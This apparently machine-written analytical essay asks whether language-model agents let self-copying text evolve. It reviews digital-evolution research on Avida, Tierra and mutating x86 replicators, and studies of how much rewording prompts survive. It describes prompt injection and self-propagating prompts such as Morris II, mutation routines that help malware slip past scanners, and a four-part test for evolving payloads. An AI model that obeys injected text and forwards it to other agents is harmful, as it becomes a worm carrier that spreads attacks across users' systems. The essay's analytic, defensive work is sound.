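# Whether language-model agents remove the evolvability barrier for software replicators

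## What it takes for software to evolve, and why machine code is thought unable to

A replicator is anything that causes copies of itself to appear, such as a gene. In computing, replicators include viruses, which attach themselves to other programs, worms, which travel from machine to machine on their own, and passages of ordinary text that lead AI systems to pass them on. Living replicators evolve. Small changes arise by accident during copying, the changes that help a replicator spread become common, and over many generations new abilities build up that nobody planned. Computer viruses and worms have copied themselves since the 1980s, but on the usual account they have not evolved this way, and people wrote both the original programs and the improvements.

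Machine code, the numerical instructions that a processor carries out, is commonly thought unable to evolve because an accidental change nearly always breaks the program, and natural selection cannot build on broken programs. A text instruction passed between AI systems may escape this limit, because the system that receives it can often act correctly on a reworded or garbled version and may even repair it. But evolution requires more than tolerance of errors, so this may not be enough.

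### The conditions of evolution

*Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011) reduces evolution to three elements: replication, variation and differential fitness. Replication means making copies. Variation means that the copies differ, and it counts only if it is heritable, meaning that copies pass their differences on to their own copies. Differential fitness means that these differences affect how many copies each variant leaves. If a worm's file loses a few bytes in transmission, every later copy made from it will lack the same bytes, so the change is heritable. A worm that runs slowly because it is on an old computer will not pass that slowness on to its copies on new computers, so selection cannot act on it.

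Computer viruses replicate by definition, and they undergo selection because antivirus software removes some and misses others, but they lack useful variation. Iliopoulos and colleagues think time is not an obstacle. They note that a laboratory population of the bacterium *E. coli* evolved the ability to feed on citrate after about 31,500 generations, and they estimate that computer viruses could go through a comparable number in weeks.

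Many software replicators vary in appearance. Some contain routines that rewrite the program's outward form at every copy, so a scanner looking for a fixed pattern of bytes will miss it. Iliopoulos and colleagues call this cryptic variation, in which the replicator looks different but does exactly what it did before. Functional variation is a change in what the replicator does. Attackers created over 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007, but the researchers knew of no malware built to change its function from one generation to the next. Without functional variation, they argue, differential fitness can never arise, since a defence that recognises the behaviour catches all the variants.

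That conclusion goes a little too far, because they themselves describe a copy of the virus W95/CIH in which accidental corruption altered a nonessential stretch of code. The copy replicated as before, but most scanners no longer recognised it. A change in appearance alone can therefore affect spread when the defence relies on appearance, so whether a change is neutral depends on the environment as much as on the replicator. The distinction still matters, because a lineage that changes only its appearance gains no new abilities however long it runs.

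### The evolvability barrier

The evolvability barrier is the claim that changes to machine code are so often fatal that copying errors leave no working variants for selection to act on. Iliopoulos and colleagues state that the high share of lethal mutations in binary code would make evolution impossible. Their figures come from earlier work on program languages. The x86 instruction set, which most personal computers use, tolerates changes to only a fraction of a percent of the code, while the small languages that researchers devise for artificial-life experiments tolerate changes to anywhere from several percent to tens of percent. They write that, ideally, between 10% and 40% of mutations should be neutral for a population to evolve.

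The argument here depends on the neutral fraction, the share of single changes that leave a replicator working as well as before. In *Evolution of Genetic Organization in Digital Organisms*, Ofria and Adami measure it using Avida, a platform on which short self-copying programs compete for processor time. They make every possible single-instruction change to a program, run each mutant in isolation, and count those that reproduce at the same rate as the original. A program of 100 instructions in a language of 28 commands has 2,700 such mutants. Iliopoulos and colleagues count every mutant that can still reproduce at all, so their definition gives a neutral fraction at least as high. Mutation tolerance, which biologists call mutational robustness, is a related term for how much a replicator can change in total and still work.

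The claimed barrier concerns only random changes to single instructions. Iliopoulos and colleagues themselves propose a way around it, in which a mutation is a whole piece of working code taken from elsewhere on the machine. Such a mutation is much more likely to be harmless, and occasionally it will help. On this view, the obstacle lies in the source of the changes as well as in the language. A source that produced code following the language's rules would generate far fewer broken programs, and a language model is an obvious candidate.

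### The error threshold

Whether a replicator survives copying errors also depends on its length, the error rate and how fast it multiplies. The chemist Manfred Eigen combined these factors in a 1971 theory of self-copying molecules. His error threshold is the rate of copying error above which a replicator loses working copies to error faster than it makes new ones.

The formula takes three steps. Let a replicator consist of L units, such as instructions or letters, and let each unit suffer an error with probability u during copying. A share v of such errors is neutral, so the chance that a given unit suffers a damaging error is u(1 − v). If the errors strike independently, the probability that the whole copy still works is

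Q = (1 − u(1 − v))^L

Ofria, Adami and Collier, in *Selective Pressures on Genomes in Molecular Evolution*, derive the same expression and call it neutral fidelity. They compare neutral mutations to the many ways of expressing one concept in English. The last step is the condition for survival. A working type persists if its reproductive advantage over its own defective offspring, multiplied by Q, exceeds 1. Takeuchi, Poorthuis and Hogeweg (2005), in *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution*, derive this condition from equations for competition between the two. Broken software usually does not copy itself, so it does not compete. In that case, the number of copies a working replicator makes before it disappears, multiplied by Q, must exceed 1.

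A replicator of 1,000 units with an error rate of 1% per unit averages ten errors per copy. The table shows how much depends on the neutral fraction for such a replicator. The lowest value, 0.003, is of the order of magnitude that Iliopoulos and colleagues give for machine code, and 0.4 is the top of their favourable range. The value 0.95 is an unmeasured assumption about a very error-tolerant medium.

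| Neutral fraction v | Probability Q of a working copy | Advantage needed to persist | Longest replicator that a tenfold advantage can sustain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | about 0.00004 | about 22,000 | about 230 units |
| 0.4 | about 0.002 | about 410 | about 380 units |
| 0.95 | about 0.61 | about 1.65 | about 4,600 units |

At machine code's neutral fraction, only about one copy in 22,000 works. Raising the fraction to 0.4 makes a working copy more than fifty times as likely, but the replicator would still die out unless it multiplied at an enormous rate. A modest advantage is enough only when the fraction reaches 0.95.

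Real computers copy files almost perfectly, which keeps an ordinary virus far below the threshold but also deprives it of variation. The barrier is therefore better seen as two-sided. At a low error rate few copies differ from their parent, and at a high one few of those that differ still work. Ofria and Adami measure the probability that a copy differs from its parent and yet works equally well, which they treat as the pace at which a population explores new forms. This probability is highest at an intermediate error rate, where it reaches about one copy in 900 for v = 0.003, nearly one in five for v = 0.4, and about four in five for v = 0.95. Even at one in 900, a worm with a million copies would produce about a thousand working variants per generation, though nearly two thirds of its copies would break each time. On this arithmetic "forbid" is too strong a word, at least for large populations.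 The barrier makes evolution in machine code wasteful and slow, and it makes improvement slower still because beneficial changes are much rarer than neutral ones.

Theorists disagree about how far neutrality can raise the threshold. According to *Chance and Necessity in Evolution*, a study of RNA, the threshold disappears once the neutral fraction passes a certain level, and no mutation rate can then eliminate the working type. Takeuchi and colleagues dispute a result of this form. Near the threshold each copy carries several errors, all of which must be neutral, so the chance of survival falls as the neutral fraction raised to the power of the number of errors. In their simulations of an RNA molecule of 76 units with a tenfold advantage, the threshold lay between 4.5% and 4.8% error per unit, close to the 5% that their formula predicted for the observed neutral fraction of about 0.4. The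 same formula gives about 3% with no neutrality, so by this estimate neutrality raised the threshold by only about two percentage points.

The model omits some things that matter for software. It ignores back mutation, in which a broken copy regains its function through a further change. It also leaves out beneficial changes, because it covers only whether an existing type can persist. And it assumes that changes do not interact. Takeuchi and colleagues tested this assumption for their RNA molecule and found that five changes, each harmless alone, together destroyed the structure in up to 35% of cases. Chance matters too when the population is finite. *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines* (2011), which applies Eigen's theory to simple abstract computers, notes that in a finite population without back mutation, random drift always extinguishes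 the original type eventually. The threshold is also not always sharp. In *Linear algebra of the permutation invariant Crow-Kimura model of prebiotic evolution* (2013), the transition is sharp when one sequence is much fitter than all the others, but not when each error adds a separate small loss.

The neutral fraction can also shift. When Ofria and colleagues bred fixed-length Avida programs at three mutation rates, the populations under the higher rates evolved code that was more tolerant of mutations. In all three sets, tolerance then declined slowly as the programs acquired new functions, because mutations could now do damage at positions that had been idle. A replicator may therefore become more fragile as it gains abilities.

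### Why tolerance is not yet evolvability

If every change were neutral, Q would equal 1 at any error rate and the threshold would vanish. But evolution would stop too, because all variants would spread equally well and selection would have no differences to act on. Likewise, if a text works in any wording, selection cannot act on its wording. Biologists have long debated the tension between robustness, which keeps a function intact under mutation, and evolvability, the capacity to produce heritable variation in function.

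The biologist Wagner (2007), in *Robustness and evolvability*, proposed resolving the tension between the two by distinguishing a sequence from the function it performs. He studied RNA molecules of 30 units and treated the shape each molecule folds into as its function. For a single sequence, the more of its 90 possible single changes leave the shape intact, the fewer new shapes are one change away (the correlation in his sample was −0.64). But for a shape, taken together with all the sequences that fold into it, robustness and the number of new shapes within reach are positively correlated (0.55). Many sequences fold into a robust shape. They are linked to one another by single neutral changes, and different sequences in this network have mostly different neighbours. A population can therefore drift through the network without losing its function and reach sequences from which new functions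 are one change away.

Wagner tested this with populations of 500 molecules that selection held to their starting shape. After ten generations, populations with a common and robust shape had on average 2,118 different shapes within one mutation, compared with 874 for populations with a rare and fragile shape. But the robustness of the starting point made practically no difference to how long a random search took to find one particular target shape.

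*Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation* (Draghi, Parsons and colleagues, 2010) presents a model of when robustness speeds adaptation. Each genotype can reach K of P possible new functions by a single mutation, and a neutral mutation gives it a new set of K. If K is smaller than P, adaptation is fastest at an intermediate level of robustness, because with too little, most mutants die before they can produce anything useful, and with too much, useful mutations are rare. If K equals P, every genotype can already reach every function directly, so robustness only delays adaptation. For simulated RNA of 40 units, the researchers estimated K at about 19 and P at more than 60,000, well inside the range where some robustness helps.

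Syrowatka, in *Evolvability and Robustness A Paradox in Evolutionary Theory*, concluded from two mathematical models that the relationship between robustness and evolvability depends on the mechanisms that shape how forms map to functions. This mapping differs between systems, so we can't assume that the pattern in RNA holds for programs or prose. If a language model can turn any wording of an instruction into any other instruction in one step, harmless rewordings aren't needed to reach new instructions. But they can help if the current wording influences what the next version is likely to become.

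### Agents that act on text and pass it on

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in response to its input. A language-model agent connects such a model to tools. The model writes an action, such as opening a web page, editing a file or sending a message. The surrounding software performs the action and returns the result to the model as text, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

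The model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as a single stream of text. Developers train models to give the owner's instructions priority, but nothing in the format enforces this. If an e-mail contains an instruction addressed to the agent, an agent asked only to summarise the e-mail may carry out that instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It resembles older attacks in which a program mistakes data for code, except that the "code" here is ordinary language.

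A text that can get an agent to act can also get it to pass the text on. The agent may include the text in a reply, store it in a shared document or write it into notes that it or another agent will read later. If the text contains instructions to do this and the next agent follows them, the text is a replicator. Researchers demonstrated this in 2024 with a self-propagating prompt named Morris II. The carrier is the agent that reads the text, acts on it and passes it on. The carried text is the whole message that travels. Security papers often call it the "payload", though some use that word only for the harmful act the agent is instructed to perform.

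Carriers can copy a message verbatim or by rewriting it, and the theory above applies differently to each. In verbatim copying, the carrier passes on a file or text unchanged, much as a computer copies a virus. In copying by rewriting, a model generates the text again and the wording can change. A rewritten message may differ from its source in dozens of words at once, and the changes depend on one another, since a model that alters the start of a sentence will fit the rest to it. The per-unit formula for Q therefore does not suit rewriting. Takeuchi and colleagues start from a more general condition that does, because it requires only the share of all copies that still work, however many units have changed. An experimenter can measure that share directly by having a model rewrite a message many times and counting the versions that still work.

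*Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes the paradox that Eigen's threshold creates for early life. Without enzymes to correct copying errors, a molecule must stay short, but a short molecule has no room to encode those enzymes. A text carried by a language model avoids this problem because the model can interpret and repair damaged sentences, and the text does not have to contain or copy the model. However, the model restores the text to a plausible version, which may not be the one that spread best.

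### Four tests

Finding that altered instructions still work would therefore remove one obstacle but leave others. Four tests distinguish these obstacles: tolerance, inheritance, selection and accumulation.

A replicator tolerates change if its changed copies still work. For a text that spreads through carriers, this means the carrier must still carry out the instruction and pass the text on. A rewording that keeps the instruction but drops the request to forward the message preserves the function but stops the text from spreading. Tolerance should be measured by the share of changed copies that can spread again, judged against the number of new carriers each one reaches.

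Inheritance requires that a change in one copy also appear in the copies made from it. Verbatim copying preserves changes perfectly but by itself produces almost none. Rewriting produces many, but the next agent to rewrite the text may replace the new wording with its own habitual phrasing. An experiment that rewrites one original a hundred times and tests the results measures only tolerance to change. To measure inheritance, it would need chains of rewrites, each made from the one before.

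For selection to occur, inherited differences between variants must affect how well they spread. One version may reach more agents merely because it started in a busier network. To rule this out, an experiment can place several variants in the same population of carriers under the same conditions and track their numbers. A cryptic change, which alters a variant's text but not its behavior, can still give it an advantage in this test when a filter goes by wording, much as corruption helped the CIH virus evade scanners. Researchers should therefore report whether the winning variant did something new or only looked new.

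Accumulation is the hardest requirement to show. Gains must build on earlier gains over successive generations, with no designer choosing among them. It is breeding when an attacker tries a hundred wordings and releases the best one, or when a program scores candidates against a goal its author set. The case is less clear when the carrier itself improves the text, because Darwinian evolution does not require changes to be blind, and a skilful rewriting model may therefore count as a source of variation. But if any carrier could produce the improved version from the original in one step, nothing has accumulated, and the improvement comes from the model's skill. Evidence for accumulation would be a late descendant that spreads better than its ancestors among the same carriers, through a series of inherited changes that no person or external score selected.

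## Machine code and other program languages under random change

The case for the evolvability barrier rests largely on tolerance figures from Iliopoulos and colleagues: fractions of a percent for x86, several to tens of percent for artificial-life languages, and an ideal range of 10% to 40%. They cite no source for the artificial-life range. For the other two figures, they cite Ofria, Adami and Collier (2002), *Design of Evolvable Computer Languages*, which contains no measurements of x86 code.

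### What the cited paper measured

Ofria and colleagues ran all their experiments in Avida, on simulated processors. The fragile language in their paper is Redcode, which comes from Core Wars, a game in which programs fight over a computer's memory. In 1990, Steen Rasmussen and colleagues filled a simulated memory with self-copying Redcode programs and added occasional copying errors, and the populations died out. Ofria and colleagues made a version of Redcode for Avida and found that over 99.7% of mutations in executed code were harmful and nearly all the others were neutral. They ran 100 populations for at least 2,000 generations each, and no beneficial mutations appeared after the first 70 generations.

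Another reason Rasmussen failed was that his programs shared one memory, where a single broken program could overwrite hundreds of others before it stopped. Avida gives each program its own protected memory. Large populations of Redcode programs kept their working code under this protection, but they did not improve.

The remaining 0.3% is probably the figure that Iliopoulos and colleagues carried over to x86. The analogy is reasonable because x86, like Redcode, packs an operation and the numbers it works on into one instruction, but it is not direct evidence about x86.

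Another number in the paper is hard to reconcile with a minimum of 10%. The researchers started most of their evolving populations from a hand-written program in Avida's own languages, which count as tolerant. Only 0.5% of the possible single changes to this ancestor were neutral or beneficial, which Ofria and colleagues attributed to "clumsy human design". Its descendants became more tolerant and adapted well. A population can therefore start to evolve from a neutral fraction close to that of Redcode, provided the language allows its programs to become more tolerant. The paper's text gives no minimum for evolution. If the range of 10% to 40% comes from its chart of evolved programs, it describes the tolerance those programs had reached, not the tolerance they needed to start evolving.

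### What makes a language tolerant

The first machine language that evolved successfully belonged to Tierra, a simulated computer that the biologist Thomas Ray built in the early 1990s. Self-copying programs compete there for memory and processor time. In *The Genetic Language*, Ray (1995) describes comparing the machine code of Intel's 80X86 processors with the genetic code to find out why the first is brittle and the second robust. DNA has 64 three-letter words, which stand for 20 amino acids. A machine instruction typically takes 16 to 32 bits, which allows tens of thousands to billions of patterns, although the processor can perform at most a few hundred operations. The extra patterns come from numbers inside the instructions, such as a value to add or an address to jump to. Ray suspected that a random swap among billions of patterns is much less likely to produce something meaningful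 than a swap among 64.

In *The Tierran Language*, Ray (1995) explains that he left numeric operands out of Tierra's instructions. Tierra has 32 instructions of five bits each, and every five-bit pattern is a valid instruction. A program builds any number it uses by flipping and shifting bits.

Ray also changed how a program refers to its own parts. An ordinary jump instruction contains the location of its target, so it can miss if an insertion moves the target. In Tierra, a short pattern of do-nothing instructions follows the jump, and the processor searches in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern. Ray took the idea from molecules, which find their partners by matching shapes. If the processor finds no match, it sets an error flag, ignores the jump and goes on to the next instruction. Ray considers this kind of error handling the first requirement for evolvability, because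 random changes will eventually produce every possible kind of nonsensical code, which the processor must handle without crashing.

Tierra's programs evolved, but Ray had made his changes at the same time. He concedes that "nothing was learned about evolvability" from a single language that happened to work. He later tested three more languages. They differed in how well they evolved, and he still could not say which features were responsible.

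Ofria and colleagues compared five instruction sets, varying one feature at a time. They ran 100 populations of 3,600 programs with each set and gave extra processor time to programs that performed logical calculations. Removing the do-nothing instructions also removed addressing by pattern, and programs then rarely changed length and adapted poorly. Adaptation also slowed when they expanded the standard set from 28 instructions to 84 without adding new capabilities. They attribute this to a smaller share of the possible changes being useful.

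They also found that tolerance to one kind of change does not guarantee tolerance to another. The ancestral program measured its own length by searching for a pattern at its end, so it could grow or shrink without trouble. In many populations, this method was replaced by a shortcut in which the program searched for its copying loop instead and calculated its length from the distance to the loop, typically by doubling that distance. The shortcut spread by selection because it made copying faster, but afterwards the length could change only if several instructions changed together. With the standard instruction set, 44.5% of populations had become locked into such a method within the first 2,000 updates, Avida's unit of time. The share was only 3% in a version where a pattern matched an identical pattern instead of its complement.

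Selection can also have the opposite effect. According to *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms* (2004), Avida programs became more robust because their instructions became more independent of one another. The change often slowed their replication somewhat, but it was the best way to survive high mutation rates.

### Experiments on an ordinary x86 computer

Tierra and Avida are simulations whose designers could choose the rules. Sperl (2010), in *Taking the redpill*, moved the experiment to an ordinary Windows computer. He considered x86 code unsuitable because it has many instructions, combines operations with their arguments, and uses instructions of varying length with nothing to mark where each one ends. So he wrote a replicator in an intermediate language of 49 instructions, in which each byte stands for one instruction. A byte has 256 possible values, so several values can represent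 the same instruction, as several DNA codons can represent the same amino acid. A small translator inside the program converted the bytes to x86 code each time it ran. The program copied itself within a single directory and flipped random bits in its copies, while separate guard programs shut down copies that crashed or got stuck.

In the first long run, all the copies were identical after some hundred generations because a mutation had disabled the instruction that flipped the bits. A program that no longer mutated had no broken offspring, so its line took over. Sperl then added a guard that deleted identical copies with a certain probability. In the next run, which he estimates at 400 to 600 generations, 100 sampled descendants differed from the ancestor in 192 places on average. Many of these changes were in unused parts of the file. He decoded two of the changes in working code and found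 both harmless. One had no effect on behaviour, and the other let the program use three more characters in its file names.

To compare this language with plain x86, Sperl used a replicator from 2005 that mutated its x86 code directly. He estimated the share of harmless mutations by dividing the density of mutations in working code by their density in padding, the filler bytes in a program file that are never run. Mutations in padding do no harm, so their density there indicates how many occurred. In the x86 program he counted 10 mutations in 683 bytes of code and 284 in 2,229 bytes of padding, which gives 11.5%. For the intermediate language he reports 42.4%, but he mistakenly divides by a padding density of 0.092. His own counts give 0.062, which makes the share about 62%.

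Either result favours the intermediate language, though the data are limited. With only ten mutations in the x86 code, chance alone could have halved or nearly doubled the figure. The mutations were also not independent, because Sperl counted only those present in more than 50 of 2,500 files, and related files share mutations. Even half of 11.5% would still be many times the fractions of a percent that Iliopoulos and colleagues assume.

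Sperl (2011), in *Imitation of Life*, extended the system and looked for the mutation rate at which a population dies out. For a 20,480-byte program that made three copies of itself, this critical rate was between one change per 9,001 bytes and one per 11,003, or about two changes per copy. At the error threshold, a replicator with three offspring dies out once fewer than a third of its copies work. If changes occur independently and every working copy reproduces in full, the critical rate implies that roughly 41% to 52% of all changes, to padding as well as code, were harmless.

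Longer changes could be harmless too. Sperl placed 100,000 random instructions in a part of the program that the translator skipped, and mutations sometimes brought sequences of these instructions into use. The longest such sequence had 33 instructions, and the program still worked. Another called an operating-system function without causing a crash.

The most suggestive event came about seven and a half hours into a 12-hour run, when some descendants were largely escaping the guard that deleted identical copies. This looks like a heritable, and perhaps functional, change that improved survival. But Sperl did not work out what had changed, and he reports no further gains built on it. Neither paper shows a lineage acquiring one new ability on top of another.

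### Ordinary programs with rearranged code

Software engineers have also mutated programs for decades, to find gaps in their tests. They assume that a mutant that passes has exposed a weak test. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2018), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, instead took passing mutants as a sign that programs tolerate mutation. They mutated 22 programs, including the text-search tool grep, several web servers and four textbook sorting routines. On average, 36.8% of the mutants passed every test, and the lowest share for any program was 21.2%.

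The researchers mutated both source code, the text that programmers write, and assembly, a readable listing of the processor's own instructions. The assembly was x86, compiled for a 64-bit Intel computer. The average was 33.9% for source code and 39.6% for assembly. Each mutation copied one statement or instruction to a random place, deleted one, or swapped two. The researchers changed only code that the tests ran, since changes elsewhere would probably have gone unnoticed, and they counted mutants with identical compiled code as one.

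Weak tests could still explain the result, so Schulte and colleagues compared programs whose tests varied in thoroughness. For the sorting routines, whose tests covered every instruction, an average of 26.7% of mutants passed. The average was 29.8% for four programs from a software-testing research collection, most of which had thousands of tests each, and 43.7% for everyday software with patchier tests. The researchers also examined 35 passing mutants of one sorting routine by hand and found that all 35 sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spacing of their output, ten changed internal values that no longer mattered, and six did some redundant work.

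The study's conclusion that tolerance depends little on the tests is too strong for some of the programs. In an audio encoder, 22.1% of assembly mutations were neutral with one set of tests and 72.3% with another. The 27% to 30% found for the well-tested programs is a safer estimate of tolerance than the overall average.

Harmless changes could also accumulate. The researchers applied 250 successive mutations to a sorting routine of fewer than 200 lines of assembly, keeping only variants that passed the tests at every step. The variants became more tolerant of mutation, even when the researchers did not allow them to grow longer. Wagner's RNA populations drifted through neutral changes in much the same way.

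Some neutral changes proved useful later. Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and generated 5,000 neutral variants of each program, judging neutrality by tests that did not detect the bugs. In eight of the programs, at least one variant repaired a bug. Altogether, 207 of the 55,000 variants did so, about four in a thousand. The bugs were simple, and those that a deletion or a small substitution could undo were the easiest to repair, so the rate is weak evidence about more complex improvements. Still, the experiment measured a supply of useful changes in ordinary software, whereas the Redcode populations had practically none.

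### Why the figures differ

The estimates run from under 1% to 85%, and they measure different things.

| Program | Random change | What counted as working | Share still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redcode in Avida (Ofria and colleagues) | Single mutations in executed code | Reproduces at least as fast | Under 0.3% |
| Hand-written Avida ancestor (Ofria and colleagues) | Every possible replacement of one instruction | Reproduces at least as fast | 0.5% |
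| x86 replicator (Sperl) | Point mutations | Survives and spreads in the population | About 11% |
| Replicator in intermediate language (Sperl) | Point mutations | Survives and spreads in the population | 42% as reported, about 62% from his counts |
| Sorting routines (Schulte and colleagues) | Statement or instruction copied, deleted or swapped | Passes thorough tests | 27% |
| All 22 programs (Schulte and colleagues) | Statement or instruction copied, deleted or swapped | Passes the available tests | 37% |
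| Bubble sort, a simple sorting routine (Schulte and colleagues) | Statement or instruction copied, deleted or swapped | Compiles and runs without crashing | 85% |

The share of mutations that are neutral depends heavily on the kind of mutation. Schulte and colleagues only rearranged instructions that were already in the program, so every piece they inserted was valid. A flipped bit in finished machine code can produce an instruction that the processor does not recognise, or one of a different length, which makes the processor misread the bytes that follow. The researchers accept that a programmer could devise mutations to produce almost any level of tolerance. They also collected results from four earlier papers that used a different set of mutations, in which 6% to 10% of mutants were exactly equivalent to the original program. That range is a lower limit on the neutral share, but it is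 well below 37%.

An inserted instruction is less likely to break a program in assembly than in finished machine code. In assembly, a jump refers to its target by name, and a program called the assembler later replaces the names with numerical addresses, so the jump still reaches its target after an insertion. Schulte's mutants therefore had something close to Tierra's addressing by pattern, even though they ended up as x86 code. A virus that copies its finished machine code has no assembler to recalculate its addresses, so the same insertion would often be fatal.

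The share of mutants that still work also depends on the test. In Avida, a mutant that reproduces a little more slowly counts as a failure, because its faster relatives will displace it. Schulte's tests ignored speed. For the bubble sort, the share of mutants that passed rose from about 26% to 85% when they only had to run without crashing, rather than produce correct output. A virus falls somewhere between these standards, since it doesn't have to preserve everything its author wrote, only the ability to make copies that can copy themselves.

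Macro viruses show how much this can help. They are small scripts inside documents, interpreted by the application that opens the document. Iliopoulos and colleagues report that a fault in Microsoft Word randomly corrupted such scripts and created thousands of variants. The original viruses contained error handlers that made the interpreter continue after a failure, so it often skipped the damaged parts. A variant could still spread as long as the one command that copied it remained intact, and its copies inherited the damage. Nobody counted the variants that failed, so the neutral fraction is unknown, and there is no sign that improvements accumulated. Still, the case is a precedent outside the laboratory for a replicator that survived random damage because its interpreter tolerated faulty code.

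### A second obstacle: copies with too few errors

Even if a language tolerated every random change, the other part of the barrier would remain, because computers copy files almost perfectly. Storage devices and networks check data for damage and correct it or request it again. Sperl considers the natural rate of copying mistakes in computers negligible, so his programs had to carry their own mutation routines. By his figures, the rate in living things ranges from about one change per 10,000 letters of DNA in each generation, for very small genomes, to one per 100 million or one per billion in humans. Human DNA has billions of letters, so every child still carries some changes. At the human rate, a program the size of Sperl's would change only once in about 5,000 to 50,000 copies.

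The accidental variants that security researchers have seen in the wild came from faults. Besides the Word corruption and the damaged copy of the CIH virus, Iliopoulos and colleagues mention worms whose code changed during transfer over a network.

A programmer can add a mutation routine, but selection then acts on the routine as well. In Sperl's first run, selection favoured the line that had lost the routine. While conditions stay the same, exact copying is an advantage because most mutations are neutral or harmful. Sperl could keep his populations varied only by deleting identical copies. Antivirus software that recognises known files might have a similar effect, because it removes exact copies and misses some altered ones. That would favour a modest mutation rate, though neither of Sperl's papers tests this against a real scanner.

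### How much of the barrier lies in the language

The x86 results are evidence against treating brittleness as a property of software in general, or even of one processor. Sperl's comparison program tolerated about one in nine point mutations in its machine code. When a translator converted the mutated bytes before they ran on the same kind of processor, the share was around half. When Schulte and colleagues rearranged x86 instructions before the assembler fixed their addresses, about 40% of the mutants passed their tests. The processor's instruction set was the same in all three cases, but the changes were made to different forms of the program.

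Tolerance of random change depends on the program as well as the language. Avida's hand-written ancestor was almost as fragile as a Redcode program, but its descendants became more tolerant without any change to the language. Schulte and colleagues suspect that human software has also become more tolerant, because code that survives decades of editing and reuse has to keep working through many careless changes. Their experiments do not test this hypothesis.

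The remaining barrier is narrower than the original claim. It applies to compact programs in finished machine code, when changes strike individual bits and the processor stops at an error. Classic computer viruses fit that description fairly well, so the usual explanation of why they have not evolved may be right. But the neutral fraction for these viruses, the case the barrier was meant to explain, is still a guess, because none of these researchers took a real x86 virus, made every possible single-bit change and counted the copies that could still replicate.

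A language that tolerates random changes does not produce new abilities by itself. By the end of the Avida experiments, programs in the version where patterns matched identical patterns had an average fitness, measured as replication rate, 63 times that of their ancestor. Sperl's programs also tolerated changes well, but they mostly drifted. Ofria and colleagues had rewarded a range of logical calculations, from simple to more complex, with extra processor time, so a program gained something at each step. On Sperl's computer, selection was weak, and apart from avoiding the guards, a program had little to gain by doing anything new.

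## How much rewording an instruction survives

Researchers can test how much rewording an English instruction tolerates much as they test a program's tolerance to changes, by giving altered versions to a language model and checking whether it still does the task. This field is called prompt sensitivity, after the prompt, which is the text a model receives. Its studies use ordinary tasks, mostly exam questions, and none of the prompts copy themselves. A carried text needs its carrier both to follow it and to pass it on, and these studies can show only that a carrier would still follow a changed instruction.

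### How much of the measured sensitivity is real

Studies from 2023 and 2024 reported that trivial changes to a prompt could ruin a model's performance. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this effect came from how researchers scored the answers. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), with 12 prompt wordings for each. For multiple-choice questions, the wordings differed in the instruction, the labels on the answer options and the requested form of reply.

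The team scored the answers in two ways. The older method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options, without using its written reply. In the newer method, a second language model judges whether the written reply matches the correct answer. On a benchmark of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 wordings under the older method, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With a model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. A model told to reply in a full sentence may assign little probability to a bare letter, even though its sentence would name the right option.

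Two further results support this explanation. For mathematics problems, the team had a rule-based scorer that recognised equivalent expressions, and the models were about as stable under it as under the judge. The team also retested two older models, which had apparently been steadier than their scores suggested. When a model judged the replies, the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 14 points to under 2.

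Two influential earlier studies used the stricter kinds of scoring. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) changed only the layout of prompts, such as colons, spaces, line breaks, capital letters and the numbering of options. Across 53 tasks, the median gap between the best and worst of ten random layouts was 7.5 points, and the largest gap reported for LLaMA-2-13B was 76. Removing the colons after two labels raised accuracy on one task from 4% to 83%. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) reworded the instructions for 39 tasks and tested 20 models. In instructions that asked for a word without a certain letter, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's score by 28 points on average and raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's by 46.

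Some of these swings were probably scoring failures, but newer studies still find large effects. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing the character between examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 points. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) tested logically related instructions that demand an exact count. One form using "avoid" lowered compliance by 20.5 points compared with a plain positive instruction, while another "avoid" form made little difference. Changes that didn't add a negative also lowered compliance, by 6.7 points when the instruction was longer and by 18.2 when the target came later in the sentence. Rigid scoring is unlikely to explain these drops, because a count is either right or wrong.

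Individual answers can also change while average accuracy stays stable. Hua and colleagues asked people to check the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark. Across all 12 wordings, 73% of the questions received the same verdict, right or wrong. The share was 88% for short factual questions and 52% for graduate-level science. In *perturber* (2026), swapping easily confused words changed around fifty answers on each model, but accuracy stayed almost the same because the edits made some right answers wrong and happened to correct others.

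Changes that cancel out in this way may not slow a replicator, because a reworded text that loses some carriers but gains as many others spreads as fast as before.

### Changes to characters, format, wording and meaning

The harm a change does depends partly on what it alters. Typing errors are the closest thing to random mutation in these studies. Language models read text as tokens, which are common words and word fragments, and *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that a wrong letter can split a familiar word into rare fragments. Even so, models usually recover the meaning. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a model that classifies short requests lost between 0.7 and 2.2 points of accuracy on average when the requests contained random typos, alone or mixed with other noise. Removing accents had no detectable effect.

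Typos reduce accuracy more on harder tasks. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) used typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, Qwen models did almost as well at the 10% rate as on clean text. On multi-step mathematics problems, their accuracy fell from about 40% to about 27% at the 70% rate. That is a serious loss, but the models kept about two thirds of their original accuracy at a typo rate that would break an ordinary program.

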